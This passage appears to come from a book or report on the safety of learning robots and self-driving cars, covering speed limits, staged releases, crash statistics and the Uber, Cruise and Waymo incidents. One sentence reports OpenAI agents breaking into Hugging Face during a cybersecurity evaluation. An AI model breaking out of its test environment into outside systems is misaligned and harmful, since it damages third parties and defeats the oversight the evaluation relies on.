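Limits on force and speed reduce the damage when every other protection fails. They work without predicting what the policy will do, as long as a controller enforces them. The kinetic energy of a moving part is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A 2-kilogram forearm moving at 1 metre per second carries 1 joule, which is unlikely to injure an adult seriously, though the risk is higher if the hand is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

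Some of the fixed arms and hands described earlier broke, moved erratically or triggered safety stops, but cutting power to the motors usually stops such machines safely. A humanoid that loses power while standing, however, may fall on someone. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. Limiting the speed of its arms does not prevent this.

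Safety standards developed around machines that don't have this problem. In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that help people at home. In 2025 it was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as walking humanoids.

Developers can also release a new policy to a few robots first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a faulty policy can hurt, but a small trial usually misses rare faults. Suppose a policy injures someone once in 10,000 hours of operation. A trial of ten robots running for 100 hours each has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If the developers then release the policy to 10,000 robots, they can expect about one injury per hour while all the robots are running. Staged release therefore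 works best for faults that are frequent or that produce many near misses before an injury.

### Who bears the cost and who gains the learning

A robot that destroys itself can't learn from the mistake, but its developer can use the recording to train other robots. When a mistake injures a person, the benefit can also go to others. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads put pedestrians and other drivers at risk to collect data for their own systems. The data helps the developer improve its product for future customers, but the injured person may never be one of them. The same could happen with home robots if an accident in one kitchen improved the policy used in thousands of others.

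The public could also benefit if the machines became safer than what they replace. But this doesn't settle who should accept the risk in the meantime, since passers-by, unlike trained operators in a laboratory, haven't agreed to be near an unfinished machine. Raji and Dobbe want the people affected to have a say in the safety requirements, rather than a small group of developers and entrepreneurs deciding them alone.

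Practice in software can also harm outsiders if the test environment is not sealed. METR investigated one such case in August 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

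## Self-driving cars and the cost of failing on public roads

Self-driving cars learn from both simulated and physical driving, and they sometimes hurt people who never agreed to take part. US rules require operators to report crashes, so the public record covers the harm as well as the progress. Most of that record comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

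### What different kinds of miles can show

A logged mile is a recording of a drive. Developers can train a policy to imitate the driver, or replay the recording to test new software. In a replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the software does. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may pass through the car it controls.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. The driving policy can then learn by reinforcement from the consequences of its actions. This feedback is less reliable if the simulated drivers behave differently from real ones, for example by giving way more readily.

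During supervised driving, a person at the wheel can take over. The person's corrections are useful training data, but the crash record measures the software and the person together. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash, and the person catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car then crashes once every million miles, but without the person it would crash a hundred times as often.

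Driverless miles test the system that passengers use, including any remote staff who advise it. Waymo argues that nothing can replace them, because human supervisors and simulators may make situations easier for the car without anyone noticing. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since driverless miles are its main advantage over its rivals. The argument is for physical experience in general, which doesn't have to include crashes.

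Adding simulated miles to road miles would give a misleading crash rate, because developers choose what happens in a simulator. The real rate is

crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where each f is how often a situation arises per mile, and p is the chance that it ends in a crash. A simulator can estimate p for a dangerous situation by running it thousands of times, but developers need road data to estimate f. If a car meets a wrong-way driver once in 2 million miles, and 10% of the simulated encounters end in a crash, wrong-way drivers cause one crash in 20 million miles. A situation that nobody has simulated is missing from the sum, even after billions of simulated miles.

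### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

If a car causes deaths at an average rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars for the research organization RAND. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test driving alone before releasing them.

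The target has changed only slightly. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which would put the target at about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would put it at about 303 million. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, separately estimates 1.12 for the first half of the year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

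Waymo's fleet has probably passed all these distances. Its total would have reached roughly 360 million miles by early December 2026 at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported. But those distances assume no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo wasn't to blame, but a count that ignores fault would include the death. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so matching the 2025 rate would take about 431 million miles, and with two deaths it would take about 572 million. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

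The national rate is also a poor comparison for a fleet's record. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the rate for all traffic can therefore make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Other differences favour Waymo. For example, the national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

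The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the car stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an online discussion of the RAND study in which Lorenzo Strigini points out that such inferences hold only if neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo updates its software regularly, so miles driven with last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's.

### Turning one road event into thousands

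Companies learn more from each dangerous event by rebuilding it in a simulator and varying it, which Waymo (2018) calls "fuzzing". Engineers might take a real encounter with a cyclist and change the cyclist's speed, the gap between the cyclist and the car, the light, the road surface and the behaviour of the car behind. Ten values for each of these five settings give 100,000 versions of one encounter, without putting a cyclist at risk. By October 2018 Waymo was simulating 10 million miles a day.

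Fuzzing works best near events that have already happened. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, is meant to simulate events further from that experience. It is a learned simulator that generates matching images for the cameras and for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. One example follows a real drive and then continues with generated images as the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, so it can draw on video of things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. The company's examples include a tornado and an elephant.

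Engineers can use such a simulator to test whether the car's software recognizes an elephant and stops, but not to learn how often elephants appear. The simulator may also mispredict what the elephant does next. In the robot experiments described earlier, world models trained mostly on successes predicted failures badly. The same weakness would be serious in a driving model, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few collisions. Waymo's published examples don't test whether its simulator has this weakness.

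Waymo also searches its ordinary driving for mistakes that caused no harm. A program called the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, along with simulated driving, and flags behaviour such as harsh braking or traffic violations. Engineers then collect similar recordings, label them automatically, retrain the networks and test them in simulation. Much of the useful failure data in this process can therefore come from near misses and minor errors.

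### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, includes the case in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

The board's full report, published in 2019, describes a combination of faults. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When it identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, a programmed delay held back emergency braking for one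 second. A car at 40 miles per hour travels about 18 metres in that time. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless braking, and had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

Simulation could probably have exposed these faults. A person crossing a dark road with a bicycle is an ordinary event and fairly easy to model. But the simulator would have needed to reproduce the changing labels. If it had simply given the planning software a "pedestrian" label, the car might have passed the test. After the crash, Uber simulated the same encounter with revised software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

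Uber changed both its software and its procedures after the crash. Engineers removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking active. Uber also put a second employee in each car and monitored the drivers' attention. The board blamed the safety driver's inattention for the crash but also criticized Uber for assessing risks and supervising drivers poorly, so a better driving policy would have fixed only part of the problem.

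### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

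In its recall report that November, Cruise traced the fault to its collision-detection software and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of such a collision over that distance was only about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate.

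A simulator could have tested how the car responded to a person trapped underneath it, but somebody would have had to think of that situation. A simulation that ends at the first impact would not have shown the fault. Fuzzing an ordinary pedestrian collision might have revealed it if the simulator had continued past the impact and modelled what the sensors detect when someone is under the car.

Cruise coded a software update that made 950 cars stay still after such collisions. The case also shows how a company can stop others from learning from a failure. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

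### Waymo and the school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

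Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The recall report, filed in December, describes this change but does not specify whether engineers wrote a rule or retrained a network. It lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

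The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of these cases may have involved the old software, because the update didn't reach every car until 17 November, but violations after that date can't have.

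In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. The district's transport director said in an interview for *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24. So testing with real buses didn't guarantee a complete fix either.

One case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. More driving practice around buses would not correct the assistant's error. Better training or a clearer view for assistants could help, as could a rule that the car must not move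 while its cameras detect a stop arm.

The original fault should have been easier to find in simulation than the one at Cruise, because school buses, their flashing lights and the law about them were all familiar, and the fault came from two parts of the software interacting. Testing every new release in simulation with long waits behind many buses might have revealed it before September. But the tests would have had to include the "certain circumstances" that triggered the behaviour, according to the recall report.

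In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo says its performance has materially improved since its software changes. We can't judge that claim from the number of violations alone, because the fleet's mileage has also grown. Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but they drive far more miles there than Waymo does. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered.

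Three weeks later, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In August, the company had given police hand signals as its example of a situation that large vision-language models help its cars understand. Waymo therefore already knew that hand signals were a problem, and hundreds of millions of miles had not been enough to make its cars handle them reliably.

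In all three cases, people diagnosed the failure and chose the repair. The cars did not improve simply by experiencing it. A shared software update can spread a repair to thousands of vehicles within days, but the August 2025 release spread a fault the same way.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published the largest peer-reviewed comparison so far, a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since applied the same general method to its 271.3 million miles.

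| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. It covers all crashes, regardless of who caused them. The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. In many of these, a human driver may have run into the back of a Waymo, which better driving by the Waymo can only partly prevent.

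The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Chance can noticeably affect a count that small, so the standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

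Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, when there is nobody inside to injure. This can't explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, and it shouldn't affect airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is in the car.

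The comparison leaves out freeways and snow, and its human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. It shows that Waymo's cars crash less than the existing traffic on these streets, but not that they drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo produced the analysis, but the crash data are public, so others can repeat it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

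A lower crash rate doesn't protect everyone equally. In January 2026, a Waymo braked but still hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for better ones. If the benchmark for human drivers is right, Waymo's cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is a strong argument for allowing a system with a record like Waymo's on public roads, but a weaker one for a new system whose crash rate is unknown.

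Waymo's three serious crashes are far too few to train a driving policy, so its cars must have learned to avoid such crashes mainly from other data, such as simulated crashes, near misses and normal driving. The crash figures don't show how much each kind of data contributed, because nobody has trained the same car with and without each one.

### Waymo and Tesla

Tesla relies on cameras and a large neural network that turns images into driving commands, and its customers supervise the software in their own cars. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and a separate program checks each path the main system proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's work on AI foundations, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo the consequences.

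Waymo describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* presents this as a criticism of Tesla. But Tesla's approach has an advantage because its customers have driven billions of supervised miles over a much wider range of roads than Waymo serves. In the robot experiments described earlier, variety in the training data often mattered more than where the data came from. Cameras also cost less than a full set of sensors, so Tesla can more easily put its system in many cars.

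The public evidence for driverless safety is much stronger for Waymo than for Tesla, mainly because most of Tesla's miles have had a person ready to take over. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. A low crash rate under supervision may reflect good software, alert supervisors or both. To compare the companies fairly, researchers would need data on Tesla's unsupervised miles and crashes, from streets similar to Waymo's and with the same definition of a crash. Even then, a difference in crash rates would not show whether lidar, maps or the separate safety check was responsible.
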